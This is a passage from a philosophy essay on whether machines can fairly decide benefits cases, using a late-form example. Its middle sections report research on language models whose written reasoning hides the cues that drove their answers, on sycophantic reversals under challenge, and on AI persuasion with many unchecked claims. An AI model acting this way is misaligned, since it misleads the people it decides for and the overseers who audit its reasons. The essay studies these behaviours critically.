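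Her main reply is hard to dispute for the date check and the risk score, but for a language model it is a claim about minds that she supports mostly by citing people who agree with her. Still, the burden of proof arguably lies with whoever wants the model to judge. Her fallback is less secure than it looks, because a human judge also has no special duties to future defendants until his appointment creates them. If a machine had every capacity the role requires, it is unclear why appointing it couldn't create the same duties.

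Susienka thinks handing over decisions to machines also harms the people who do it, because they stop feeling responsible for how their society treats its members. She borrows the legal scholar Norman Spaulding's idea that, in a free society, saying what the law requires always raises the question of whether to follow it. Officials who must apply a rule to actual people keep facing that question. For example, someone at the clerk's agency might notice how many late forms come from hospital wards. This is a good practical reason to keep people involved, although a well-kept record of complaints could show the same pattern. Susienka doesn't think it is enough to give a human the power to override the machine, partly because she expects that person to go along with it.

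### Someone who could have been in her place

The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a more political explanation of what is missing. They expect the argument that humans catch machines' errors to weaken as the machines improve, so they base their defence of human judgement on democratic equality rather than better outcomes. In a democracy, they argue, those who judge should be liable to judgement themselves, so that the judge and the judged could always, in a meaningful sense, have swapped places. They call this role-reversibility. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I", and the verdict is then part of how citizens rule themselves. They think this is among the best reasons for keeping juries, though they don't claim that juries arose because of it. A machine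 fails the test however good its verdicts are, because nobody can put it on trial.

Pasquale, who reviewed a draft of the article for Jotwell in 2019, applied the idea to benefits. He wrote that bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can grasp "on a visceral level" what it is like to lose the money. Shared experience might well make an official listen better. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson claim that role-reversibility has value even if it does not make decisions more accurate, and the argument about accurate machines depends on that claim.

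Taken literally, their test is hard for some human judges to pass. A judge who hears deportation cases is normally a citizen and so can't be deported, and a juvenile court judge will never again be a minor. One could reply that the immigration judge might have been born in another country. But the more loosely we understand "could have swapped places", the less the test constrains how the judge treats the person in front of him.

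Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes a different objection. On this view, role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, and AI judges might achieve those ends without it. One such end might be to stop people in power from handing out penalties that they will never face themselves. Human judges have to live under the law for that reason, whereas a machine has no comfort or liberty of its own to protect. (The people who control the machine do, so they would still have to live under its judgements.)

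Henderson and Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), where they argued that role-reversibility makes mercy easier and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Their argument helps a guilty defendant more than it helps the woman, because she is claiming a right rather than asking for mercy.

Role-reversibility distinguishes the clerk from the date check, which is otherwise hard to do. The clerk could fall ill, claim the same benefit and miss the same deadline. But he doesn't judge anything, since the rule leaves him no choice. If anybody judged that a person in hospital should lose her benefit, it was the people who wrote the rule, and they could fall ill too. They are just as responsible for the rule when a program applies it. So the difference between the two agencies is smaller than it seems, and may only be whether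 a person or a program tells the claimant the decision.

### Someone her anger can reach

The philosophers Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, also think that machines lack a kind of vulnerability, but they mean vulnerability to the reactions of the people one affects. The responsibility gap is usually attributed to nobody being able to predict or control what the machine did. Vallor and Vierkant reply that people often have little knowledge or control of their own behaviour either. Psychologists report that hidden biases, hunger and tiredness influence our choices (though Vallor and Vierkant note that the strength of these findings is disputed), and we often invent our reasons afterwards. We still hold each other responsible, and they think this is justified because blame and indignation can, over time, make people more alert to the harm they do. But these reactions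 only work on someone who can feel shame or remorse, or who at least has something to lose.

Vallor and Vierkant compare two diagnoses that both leave a patient permanently disabled. A clinician makes the first. She may never find out why she missed the right disease, but she and the patient both know that she has to answer for it. Her reputation and confidence are at stake, and the patient's distress may make her more careful next time. An autonomous system makes the second diagnosis, using test results the patient uploads. A medical professional checks samples of the system's work from time to time, as part of a team with engineers and data scientists. None of them has met the patient, and it is unclear which of them, if any, must answer to her. If a single doctor had invented the system, built it and used it on this patient, he might be just as unable to explain the mistake, but he would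 plainly have to answer for it. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the problem lies in the missing relationship, and that a lack of knowledge or control only makes it worse.

Vallor and Vierkant note that this problem is much older than AI. They describe an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. Ten years earlier, she could have phoned the operations team and argued for him. Now she can see little more than he can, and she refers him to an app. She can feel his anger, but directing it at her would be unfair, and both of them know it. Vallor and Vierkant add that this also injures the agent, because the situation calls for her to help and she has no power to do so.

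The clerk with the rule book is in almost her position. He passes the test of role-reversibility, because he could have been the claimant, but on Vallor and Vierkant's account he is little better than the date check. The woman's anger can upset him, but it makes no difference to her or to the next claimant. The official who refused to excuse her late form is different. If she tells him that her sister could not have known about the 28 days, he may feel that he was unfair, and he has the power to act on it.

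However, the vulnerability account has a weakness as support for premise 2, because its central example involves a mistake by the machine, and premise 2 has to hold even when the machine makes none. If the purpose of blame is to make people more responsible, blame is less useful when the decision was right. Vallor and Vierkant say that being able to address one another morally also helps to form people's moral identity and sustains trust. But those benefits go to everyone, and they do not settle whether an accurate system wrongs the particular person it refuses.

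### Recognition without a recogniser

Susienka looks for a particular human being who can recognise the woman, and Vallor and Vierkant look for one whom her reactions can affect. Humphries instead holds that recognition respect consists mainly in the position that institutions give her. He imagines a newcomer to a community whose rules put citizens first when it distributes basic goods. Every citizen disagrees with the policy and is trying to change it, but for now the newcomer goes without them. Everyone she meets has the right attitude towards her, but that isn't enough to give her the respect that an agent should have.

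Humphries suspects that they may not be necessary either. Someone might think that animals deserve no consideration but live where the law forces him to treat them well. The animals would then have a protected position whatever he thought of them. Humphries admits that this falls well short of a proof, partly because people mind displays of disrespect more than animals generally do. He argues that what matters for a person is that she really can hold others to account. Workers can do this if a mass walkout would hurt an employer who refused to explain a decision, or if they can challenge the decision before an industrial tribunal. An employer's sincere belief that workers are entitled to an explanation gives them much less.

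Humphries writes about states and the people who depend on them, but his view has clear consequences for the late form. The date check need not recognise the woman as long as she can make the agency justify the decision and get it changed when the justification fails. She then has most of the standing that recognition respect involves. If she can't do this, she lacks that standing even at the agency where an official listened to her for half an hour. Humphries also holds that respecting people as agents means providing what they need to go on acting as agents, including food, shelter and healthcare. A society that can't provide these things because a volcano has destroyed the crops does not disrespect anyone, but a rich society that denies them to people does. If the benefit pays for the woman's food and rent, all five agencies failed to respect her by stopping it, almost regardless of who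 made the decision.

The structural view is a good one to prefer when the question is whether an agency's power is legitimate because, as Humphries says, it is hard to make people hold an attitude, but a state can do a good deal about its institutions. Still, the view seems incomplete. Suppose the woman wins every appeal she brings, before officials who despise her and comply only because the law makes them. She has her standing, but few people would say she has all the recognition she could want. The structural view also still depends on people's attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is broad agreement that institutions can disrespect people, because institutions express the attitudes of those who design and maintain them. By the same reasoning, a rule with an exception for hospital patients can express respect, but only because somebody thought about those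 patients.

The philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl propose instead that a decision-maker owes the person being judged due consideration of her claims. The question is then what happens to what the woman has to say, rather than how the decision-maker regards her. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) similarly argues that a decision that can do someone serious harm should rest on "respectful deliberation", which weighs her own circumstances alongside other considerations but doesn't require a decision in her favour.

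By this standard, the date check, the risk score and the clerk all fail the woman because her stay in hospital cannot affect the result. The official with discretion does consider it, and he could defend his refusal by pointing to the sister who might have telephoned. The language model is harder to assess. If it applied the rule without exceptions, as instructed, her words could change only the wording of the letter. If the agency instead told it to excuse late forms for good cause, whether she received due consideration would depend on what consideration requires. A machine might provide it if the relevant facts need only affect the result in the right way. If the decision-maker must also understand why those facts matter, the answer depends on whether machines have the capacities that Susienka says they lack.

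### An official who doesn't care

Humans can fail to recognise people too. Imagine that the fifth agency replaces its official with one who has the same discretion but no interest in claimants. He reads every page of the woman's file, applies the good-cause standard correctly, refuses her, and forgets her name within hours.

On Darwall's account, this official may have given her all the recognition respect she could demand. He was cold, but he can still have treated her as someone entitled to his attention and to a proper decision. He also gave her due consideration, since he overlooked nothing in the file. Humphries would care mainly about whether she can challenge him. Vallor and Vierkant would care about whether she can reach him. If she can, her anger might make him less indifferent, but if the agency hides him behind a reference number, he is as invulnerable as the program. He easily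 passes the test of role-reversibility. That is awkward for Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, because they hoped that people who could have been the defendant would feel the gravity of judging, and he doesn't.

Susienka's view of him is less clear. She writes that a life-changing decision about another person ought not to leave us cold, and if bearing the weight includes a feeling, he doesn't bear it. By that standard, many tired judges and doctors would also fail, often while doing their jobs well. Elsewhere she emphasises that someone must endorse the decision knowing what it means for the person. He could do that without being moved, as a good surgeon stays calm. This less demanding reading is more plausible and fits better with her claim that people are entitled to such decisions, since nobody can guarantee what an official will feel.

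A worse official might think that claimants have no business questioning him, and read their files only because his supervisor checks. He would deny the woman recognition respect, on both Darwall's account and Susienka's, even if he reached the right decision. She would get no more recognition from him than from the date check. But he was capable of recognising her, so she can hold his contempt against him, whereas she can sensibly direct a complaint about the date check only at the people who put it there. That is a real difference, but it doesn't make him a better judge of her case. Premise 2 therefore supports replacing a program with a human only if that person sees the woman as entitled to object and has enough power to act on her objections.

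## Can a machine take part in an argument about its own decision?

According to premise 3, machines can neither recognise a person nor weigh and answer her reasons. The second claim is plainly true of the date check and the risk score, which have no way of taking in an argument. It is not obviously true of the language model at the third agency. The woman can type that the deadline exists to find abandoned claims, and that going to hospital in an ambulance is not abandoning one. The model will produce a relevant reply, and will go on replying for as long as she keeps typing. So some machines can argue, unless arguing takes more than producing relevant replies.

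### What it takes to make a claim

Many philosophers think it does take more. In 1956 the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars wrote that when we call something knowledge, we are placing a claim in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing a state of someone's mind. Robert Brandom later built a theory of language on this idea. On his account, anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment. Other people may challenge it, and the speaker must then defend or withdraw it. They may also rely on it in their own reasoning and refer doubters back to the speaker. People keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say, which Brandom calls "scorekeeping".

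When the official at the fifth agency tells the woman that her sister could have telephoned, he also commits himself to the claim that the sister knew about the deadline, or ought to have known. If the woman shows that her sister just piled the envelopes on a table without opening them, he has to find a better reason or give this one up.

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, compare the outputs of AI systems to Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a photocell. But the parrot has not claimed anything, because it doesn't treat its squawk as ruling out that the thing is green. The risk score of 0.86 fits this description well.

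A language model fits it less well, because the model can also produce the sentence "if it is red, it is not green". Sceptics reply that people treat such sentences as claims and build on them, but that the system commits itself to nothing and has no conception of owing anyone a justification, so it remains a very sophisticated tool. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) puts this in Brandom's terms, saying that a model's outputs lead the humans who read them to keep score, but the model keeps no score itself. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has not made a commitment that it is prepared to defend or for which anyone can hold it responsible. The claim about defence looks wrong, at least on the surface, since a chatbot will defend the statement well if someone disputes it, but the claim about responsibility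 is harder to dismiss.

Marchettoni (2025) takes the other side in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*. He argues that any system able to ask for and give reasons belongs in the space of reasons, however complex its neural network. An advantage of this view is that it holds machines to the standard we use for people, since we don't inspect an official's brain before arguing with him. But the two sides may mean different things by taking part in an argument. A chess program plays chess even though it doesn't care whether it wins, because chess requires only legal moves. A bet also requires a stake, so someone with no money and no prospect of any can say "I bet you a thousand pounds" without staking anything. Language models can give reasons if doing so is like making a chess move, but if it is more like betting, they may only be able to say the words.

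### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady argue that asserting something is an action for which the speaker is responsible. Most philosophers who have considered the matter hold that machines cannot be morally responsible for anything. If both points are right, machines cannot assert anything, their outputs are not testimony, and an output gives nobody a reason to believe it unless a human vouches for it. The "testimony gap" arises when nobody is in a good position to vouch for an output, for instance because the engineers can't verify what a system has learned from its data.

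Their own reason for denying that machines are responsible is controversial. To hold someone responsible, they say, we must be able to imagine that person feeling remorse, and to tell real remorse from irritation at the consequences. We do this by attending to faces and voices, and a machine that looks like a filing cabinet has neither. They add that if machines cannot be responsible, for whatever reason, the testimony gap follows. Someone who thinks that a machine could be responsible will reject that premise, and with it the argument.

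A suitably qualified person who has watched a system perform reliably may be entitled to vouch for it, even if she doesn't understand how it works. But she can't then pass the responsibility back to the system. If someone disputes the result, she owes them a justification, and answering "the machine said so" only gives them an excuse.

The gap is narrower for arguments than for testimony. If a stranger tells the woman that 28 days from 2 March is 30 March, she doesn't need to trust him, because she can count the days herself. She can likewise judge for herself whether a language model's reasoning about the purpose of deadlines is sound. She has to take someone's word only for things she can't check, such as how the agency has treated other hospital patients, why it really stopped her payments, and whether it will keep a promise to restart them.

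### Four tests

Philosophers may not settle soon whether a machine can assert anything. It is easier to say what the woman needs from whoever she argues with:

1. Are the reasons it gives the ones that produced the decision?
2. Does it change its answer for good objections and hold it against bad ones?
3. Can it alter the outcome?
4. Is it bound by what it said?

People can fail these tests too. The clerk with the rule book gives his real reason, the two dates, but has no power over the outcome. The official with discretion could pass all four tests, though a tired or prejudiced official might fail any of them.

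### Were those the real reasons?

Many recent language models write out a "chain of thought", a stretch of reasoning in ordinary words, before they give an answer. This text may not be a record of how the model reached the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) surveys how researchers have checked. In some tests, they add something irrelevant to the question, such as a remark that an authority favours a particular answer, and see whether it changes the model's answer and whether the written reasoning mentions it. Models have often followed such cues without mentioning them. In other tests, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning may have had little effect on it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in a question although its answer demonstrably depended on one.

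According to *RFEval* (2026), faithful reasoning must both agree with the answer and help to cause it. The reasoning in the letter about the 28 days could agree perfectly with the decision without having helped to cause it.

Planted hints are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of odd behaviour that arose by itself. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. A second AI system picked out unexpected behaviour, then ran 5 to 15 experiments in which it edited the prompt and measured what changed. In one case they asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain a piece of computer code. It misstated the range of numbers that a function could return in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to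 "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The misleading names had caused it. The effect of any fact F can be written as

effect(F) = P(outcome | original prompt) − P(outcome | prompt with F changed)

which here is 26/30 − 1/30, or about 83 percentage points. For their tests of prediction, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 or less.

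The third agency could test the woman's file the same way, running it 30 times as it stands, 30 times with a different surname, and 30 times without the hospital stay. If a new surname turned most of the refusals into approvals, the letter about the deadline would have left out the real cause. Nobody can test the official at the fifth agency like this, because he would remember her story from the first hearing. In this respect, a machine's reasons are easier to check than a person's. But the woman can't run the experiment herself, so she depends on the agency or an outside auditor to do it.

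She would learn less by asking the model why it refused her. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and, separately, each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to the causes of what it does. Training models to explain themselves in open-ended prose gave mixed results. When other AI systems used the explanations to make predictions, weak ones did better, but strong ones were misled by confident details that were often wrong. Larger models may improve on this. For now, it is best to treat a model's account of its own decision as a hypothesis for someone else to test.

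Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think this test sets the wrong requirement. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. If a man gives blood to get a free test for an infection, his motive explains the act but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. A judge hearing an appeal asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really moved him, even though he may be a former prosecutor who is sympathetic to the police. The three argue that human minds are black boxes too, and that people are owed a justification rather than an explanation.

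The comparison with appeals works because someone other than the trial judge can reverse him when his stated reasons fail, whatever his motives were. The woman at the third agency, however, is arguing with the decider itself. Suppose the letter cites the deadline, but the model decided against her because of her surname. She could refute every reason in the letter and still lose, because the decision never depended on them. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, and reliance on a surname seems just as relevant. Their argument does show that real reasons matter less when an independent reviewer holds the agency to its stated ones.

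### Giving way

Language models tend to adopt a user's stated view, even when it is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, and they often measure it by challenging an answer and seeing whether the model keeps it. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and become less accurate. In its own results, challenges that contained no argument led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones.

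Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found a more hopeful pattern. He put multiple-choice questions to four small open models, challenged their answers without giving a reason, and varied how much they could write in response. When the model Qwen3-4B could use at most 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), the challenge left its accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. Lee reports that a simple break-even rule governs whether such challenges help. The arithmetic is easy to reconstruct. Let a be the share of answers that were right at first, c the share of those that the model abandons, and r the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Challenges raise accuracy when

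(1 − a) × r > a × c

For example, a model that starts with 80% of its answers right and corrects 43% of the rest can abandon up to about 11% of its right answers before its overall accuracy falls. That limit is lower for a more accurate model, because it has more right answers to lose. The length of the replies or the kind of question may explain part of the disagreement with *Not One Belief*.

An appeal usually comes with reasons, and some of them are bad. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a test with four levels of rebuttal, from a bare "I don't think that's correct" up to challenges with invented supporting evidence. The rebuttal supports a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and the right answer if it was wrong. Any evidence is invented in both cases. The paper calls a switch from right to wrong "regressive" sycophancy and a switch from wrong to right "progressive"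 sycophancy. Even the second kind deserves to be called sycophancy, because a model that reaches the right answer by accepting an invented citation has done so by luck, not by responding to a good objection.

Counting changed answers therefore isn't enough in the woman's case, because a decider who passes the test should respond differently to a genuine hospital record than to a claimant who only repeats that the decision is unfair. The experiments also use questions with known answers, and her question about the hospital stay doesn't have one. An agency could easily make its model less likely to change its answer by telling it that the rule has no exceptions, but the model would then resist good objections as much as bad ones.

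Even a model that maintains its position may not make its disagreement clear. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how models respond to false statements in five languages, and included a study with 300 crowdworkers. The models often obscured their disagreement with agreeable or indirect phrasing, and how they phrased it was related to how well they corrected people's beliefs. The courteous letter that acknowledges the woman's hospital stay could lead her to think at first that she has won.

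### Arguing too well

A model could also be so persuasive that the woman gives up a good case. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

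They shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems shifted it by a further 4.6 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. In another experiment, people who talked to an AI system gave more of a £1 bonus to charity than those who talked to professional fundraisers.

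The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (r = 0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

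The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy with AI systems instructed to persuade them. A claimant may be harder to persuade, because she has her own money at stake and knows better than anyone where she was in March. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points among the participants Hackenburg and colleagues contacted five to ten months later. But a claimant who is persuaded to drop her appeal for even a month may miss the deadline. If an agency let its model defend refusals in conversation, fewer appeals would not show that the refusals had improved.

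When the researchers made the AI system write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared. The debaters had received about eight hours of coaching by then. The result suggests that an agency could make its model less overwhelming, though not more accurate, by limiting it to a short letter that sets out one reason at a time.

### Changing the result, and standing by it

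Whether a machine can alter the outcome depends on what its owners connect it to. If the agency puts a chatbot in front of the date check and gives it no access to the payments system, it will be as useless to the woman as the clerk. Engineers could give it that access in an afternoon, so nothing about machines as such makes them fail this test. But the other tests matter more once a machine passes this one, because a chatbot that gives way to bad arguments and controls the money will pay whoever is most insistent, whereas without that control it would only waste people's time.

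Being bound by what one said can mean two things, the first of which is consistency. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that anyone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France is also committed to France being a country and Paris being a city in it. Likewise, if the model tells the woman that a hospital stay can never excuse a late form, it is committed to refusing the next patient who files late. Researchers can test this by asking related questions and looking for contradictions. But *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) warns that a model can avoid every contradiction by never taking a position. A letter promising only that the agency "considers each case carefully" would be consistent with any decision, so the woman could not hold the agency to anything.

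The second meaning is liability, which requires somebody to make good on what the model said. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that when a text claims more than its evidence supports, readers rely on the excess in their own reasoning, and nobody answers for it. Consistency doesn't solve this problem, because a model could repeat the same false assurance to every claimant. The agency can solve much of it by adopting a rule that it is bound by whatever its model tells a claimant. If the model wrote that forms from hospital patients count as on time, the agency would have to restart the payments or show why it was entitled to withdraw the statement.

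That is vouching in Sparrow and Flenady's sense, done by an institution. It changes which version of premise 3 is plausible. A language model can answer a person's reasons, sometimes well, but its answers commit no one until people vouch for them. Human officials depend on institutions too, since a clerk's promise is worth little if his agency can ignore it. But an official can be ashamed of breaking his word, and whether that difference matters depends on what one thinks recognition requires.

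### The hospital objection, move by move

Computer scientists have also tried to build contestability into the structure of the argument, so that less depends on how a model replies. Formal argumentation represents a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which attack others, with rules for deciding which to accept. Piwek has proposed a formal version of Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, apply formal argumentation to appeals. A representative defends the decision and the person affected attacks it, in turns. Neither needs to see inside the system, because they are arguing about whether the decision satisfies the relevant norms, not how the system reached it.

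In this scheme, every argument has a premise and a conclusion, and there are three kinds. A supposition puts a conclusion forward, and the other side can dispute it by supposing the opposite, which amounts to asking "why?". An association argument supports its conclusion with another claim. A perception argument rests on facts in the system's input, such as a date on a form. Suppositions are the weakest arguments and perceptions are generally the strongest. The strength of an association argument depends on context, such as whether a rule contains an explicit exception. The appeal succeeds if the representative runs out of sufficiently strong arguments, and fails if the person affected does.

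The woman's appeal would begin with the agency's bare claim that her benefit should stop. She supposes that it should not, so the agency has to give a reason. It offers the association argument

A: the form arrived after 28 days → stop the benefit

and supports the premise with the two recorded dates. She could dispute these if the postmark were wrong, but they are correct. So she leaves the premise alone and attacks the conclusion with an argument of her own:

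B: the form was late because she was in hospital, and the deadline exists to find abandoned claims → do not stop the benefit

Her hospital record supports her claim about where she was. If the agency disputes what the deadline is for, she would need the text of the regulations or some evidence of why the agency adopted them. If it argues that her sister could have telephoned, she could answer that her sister never opened the post. If B withstands these objections, A and B both have true premises but opposite conclusions, and the result depends on which argument is stronger. She loses if the deciding norm is that a written deadline outranks its purpose, and wins if it is that a deadline doesn't apply where its purpose is absent.

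This scheme does better on several of the tests than a free conversation with a language model. Each side's commitments are on record, neither side can win by writing 294 words a second, and a bad objection fails however often someone repeats it. An upheld appeal would change the outcome if the agency agreed beforehand to abide by the result. But the scheme is still a proposal and needs to be tried on real disputes. Dignum and colleagues also note that automatic arbitration would require a strict list of the kinds of argument and evidence the institution will accept. If that list left out arguments from purpose, the system could not consider B, just as the date check cannot consider the hospital stay because it has no field for it.

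They allow that claimants might dispute the list itself or the relative strength of two arguments. The woman would then argue that purpose should outrank the written deadline in cases like hers. To settle this by the same method, the agency would need a further norm for ranking those arguments, and she could dispute that norm too. Eventually somebody has to decide which consideration matters more. If the agency's managers decide this in advance and refuse to discuss it, she cannot argue about the question her case depends on, though she can argue about everything else.

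## Is a machine any more impersonal than a rule or a bureaucracy?

Agencies whose managers decide in advance which arguments count, and refuse to discuss the list, are not new. Clerks using forms and fixed rules turned people away long before anyone automated a benefits office, and many of those people never met anybody who could weigh their reasons. If the date check wrongs the woman by judging her without hearing her, a clerk who only follows the rule book wrongs her in the same way. The complaint may really be about bureaucracy rather than machines, and some people defend bureaucracy.

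### Without regard for persons

Max Weber thought that impersonality was what made bureaucracy work. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he described officials who apply calculable rules "without regard for persons" and keep love, hatred and all other private feelings out of official business. He contrasted them with a lord who ruled by favour, and who might help one petitioner out of pity and ruin the next out of spite. Weber also discussed the idea of the judge as a vending machine that takes in the files and the fee and delivers a verdict, with reasons read off from the legal code. He noted that people rejected this picture angrily, perhaps because a thoroughly bureaucratic legal system would come fairly close to it.

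A claimant gains a good deal from officials like this. She doesn't have to flatter them, speak well or come from the right family. She can read the 28-day rule and plan around it, and she knows that a neighbour who files late will lose his benefit too, even if his cousin works at the agency. Someone whom officials have often disbelieved may be relieved to be judged only on two dates.

Weber did not think that everyone gained equally. He observed that formal equality before the law does little for people without property, who want the state to even out their chances in life. He also saw a danger to self-government. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) summarises his view that technically trained bureaucracies grow up in response to complex problems but concentrate authority where ordinary people cannot follow what it does. A recent American example in the paper shows that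 people can make government hard to understand without machines. To change one number in the air-quality standard for fine particles, regulators took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble to what the law calls a "concise" statement.

### Why a rule has to be wrong sometimes

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why even a good rule gives some people the wrong answer. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), he describes a restaurant with a sign that says "No dogs allowed". The owner wants to stop animals from annoying the customers, and dogs often do. But the sign also keeps out a guide dog that would have slept under the table, and it does not cover a badly behaved bear. The owner could tell the waiters to judge whether each animal would annoy anyone. They would then be applying the rule's purpose directly, and the sign would not affect their decisions.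 A rule makes a difference only if people follow it in at least some cases where it gives the wrong result, judged by its purpose.

The woman in hospital is one of those cases, so showing that the deadline misfired for her does not show that the agency should have abandoned it. The alternative is for officials to judge each late form, and they make mistakes too. Let q be the share of late forms for which the strict deadline gives the wrong result, and e the share that officials would get wrong. The deadline produces fewer mistakes whenever

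q < e

Suppose 1,000 forms arrive late, 900 from people who no longer qualify and 100 from people who do. Strictly enforcing the deadline cuts off all 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Officials who judge 85% of each group correctly make 150 mistakes, wrongly cutting off 15 people who qualify and paying 135 who don't. Someone who thinks it much worse to cut off a disabled person who is entitled to the money than to pay someone who isn't would choose the officials, even though they are wrong more often.

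Schauer also allowed for a middle position, in which officials treat a rule as a strong presumption and depart from it only when the reasons against it are exceptionally powerful. A deadline missed because of an ambulance might qualify, but one missed because of a holiday would not. The agency could let the clerk make such exceptions without changing the deadline, though each one would make the deadline slightly less predictable.

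### The symmetry thesis

In the debate about whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, some philosophers defend a "symmetry thesis", which holds that what matters morally is which decision was made and whether there was a justification for it, not whether a machine made it. They ask us to imagine an overworked and unsympathetic doctor who phones a patient, tells him he has heart problems and needs surgery, and explains nothing. The patient seems to have the same complaint he would have against a machine. On their view, people have a general right to explanations because they need to understand important decisions to form and act on their own reasons. This right doesn't depend on a machine making the decision, though machines may threaten people's ability to form and act on their own reasons more often.

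They add that no decision is purely automated, since people choose the data and the thresholds and decide to let the computer reject claims. Those people owe the claimant an explanation.

The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary published by MINT, a research group on machine intelligence. If they are right and the symmetry thesis is true, then people who deal with human officials have no such general right either.

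Applied to hearings, the thesis means that the woman's right to be heard depends on what she stands to lose and why the agency is taking it from her. The clerk's agency and the agency that uses the date check therefore owe her the same thing, whether that is a hearing or only correct arithmetic. This is a serious objection to the view that automation itself creates the right. It is a weaker objection to premise 1, which requires a hearing whoever decides and so already applied to the clerk.

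A human and a machine may still differ in their ability to provide what people are owed. The official with discretion can decide the woman's case and hear her objections in the same half hour, whereas an agency that uses the date check has to employ somebody else to hear them. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, accepts a difference of this kind, although his main argument favours the symmetry thesis. He points out that we constantly rely on decisions we cannot examine, such as a bank manager's verdict on a loan or a medical body's standards of care. He calls this a division of deliberative labour, and argues that accepting a result isn't wrong merely because we can't follow the reasoning. But he thinks we can, at least in principle, discuss other people's reasons with them, which we can't do with the most complex algorithms. In practice, a bank manager who never answers letters gives us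 no more chance to discuss reasons than the algorithm does.

### What a clerk can do

The clerk has no authority to excuse the late form, but he can do things the date check cannot. He could leave the file in a drawer until someone finds a way round the problem, or stamp the form with an earlier date. He could tell his manager that the rule is cutting off hospital patients, and if nothing happened he could tell a journalist or refuse to process any more late forms.

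The clerk's options are easy to overrate. The woman has no right to a clerk who breaks the rules, and most clerks follow them. A clerk who backdates a form for her might also do it for his friends, and Weber's officials were supposed to end that kind of favouritism. Reporting a bad rule is different, because it helps claimants the clerk has never met and still leaves them all treated equally. A record of complaints can partly replace such reports, but only if managers want to know what it shows.

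Clerks also matter because a bureaucracy needs many of them. An agency that wants to impose an unjust rule on half a million people has to get hundreds of employees to apply it, and any of them might object. If a program applies the rule, the agency needs only a few people to agree, once. This difference between machines and human staff doesn't depend on whether either one hears the woman's case. How much it protects people in practice depends on the staff, and plenty of bureaucracies have carried out unjust rules with little resistance from their employees.

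Language models complicate the contrast because they sometimes refuse instructions. An agency could also set one to flag any file where the deadline seems to defeat its own purpose, and it might do this more reliably than a bored clerk. But the agency would decide whether the model flagged files at all and who saw the flags. It could also replace a model that refused too often without dismissing an employee who might then testify in court.

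### Judged by resemblance to others

The risk score seems impersonal in a further way, because the woman's score of 0.86 depends partly on what happened to other claimants with similar records, whereas the deadline concerns what she herself did. This appears to violate an ideal that the computer scientist Reuben Binns calls individual justice in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). Under this ideal, a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to other cases or generalising from them. Learning algorithms can only generalise, so Binns argues that human judgement alone can serve this ideal.

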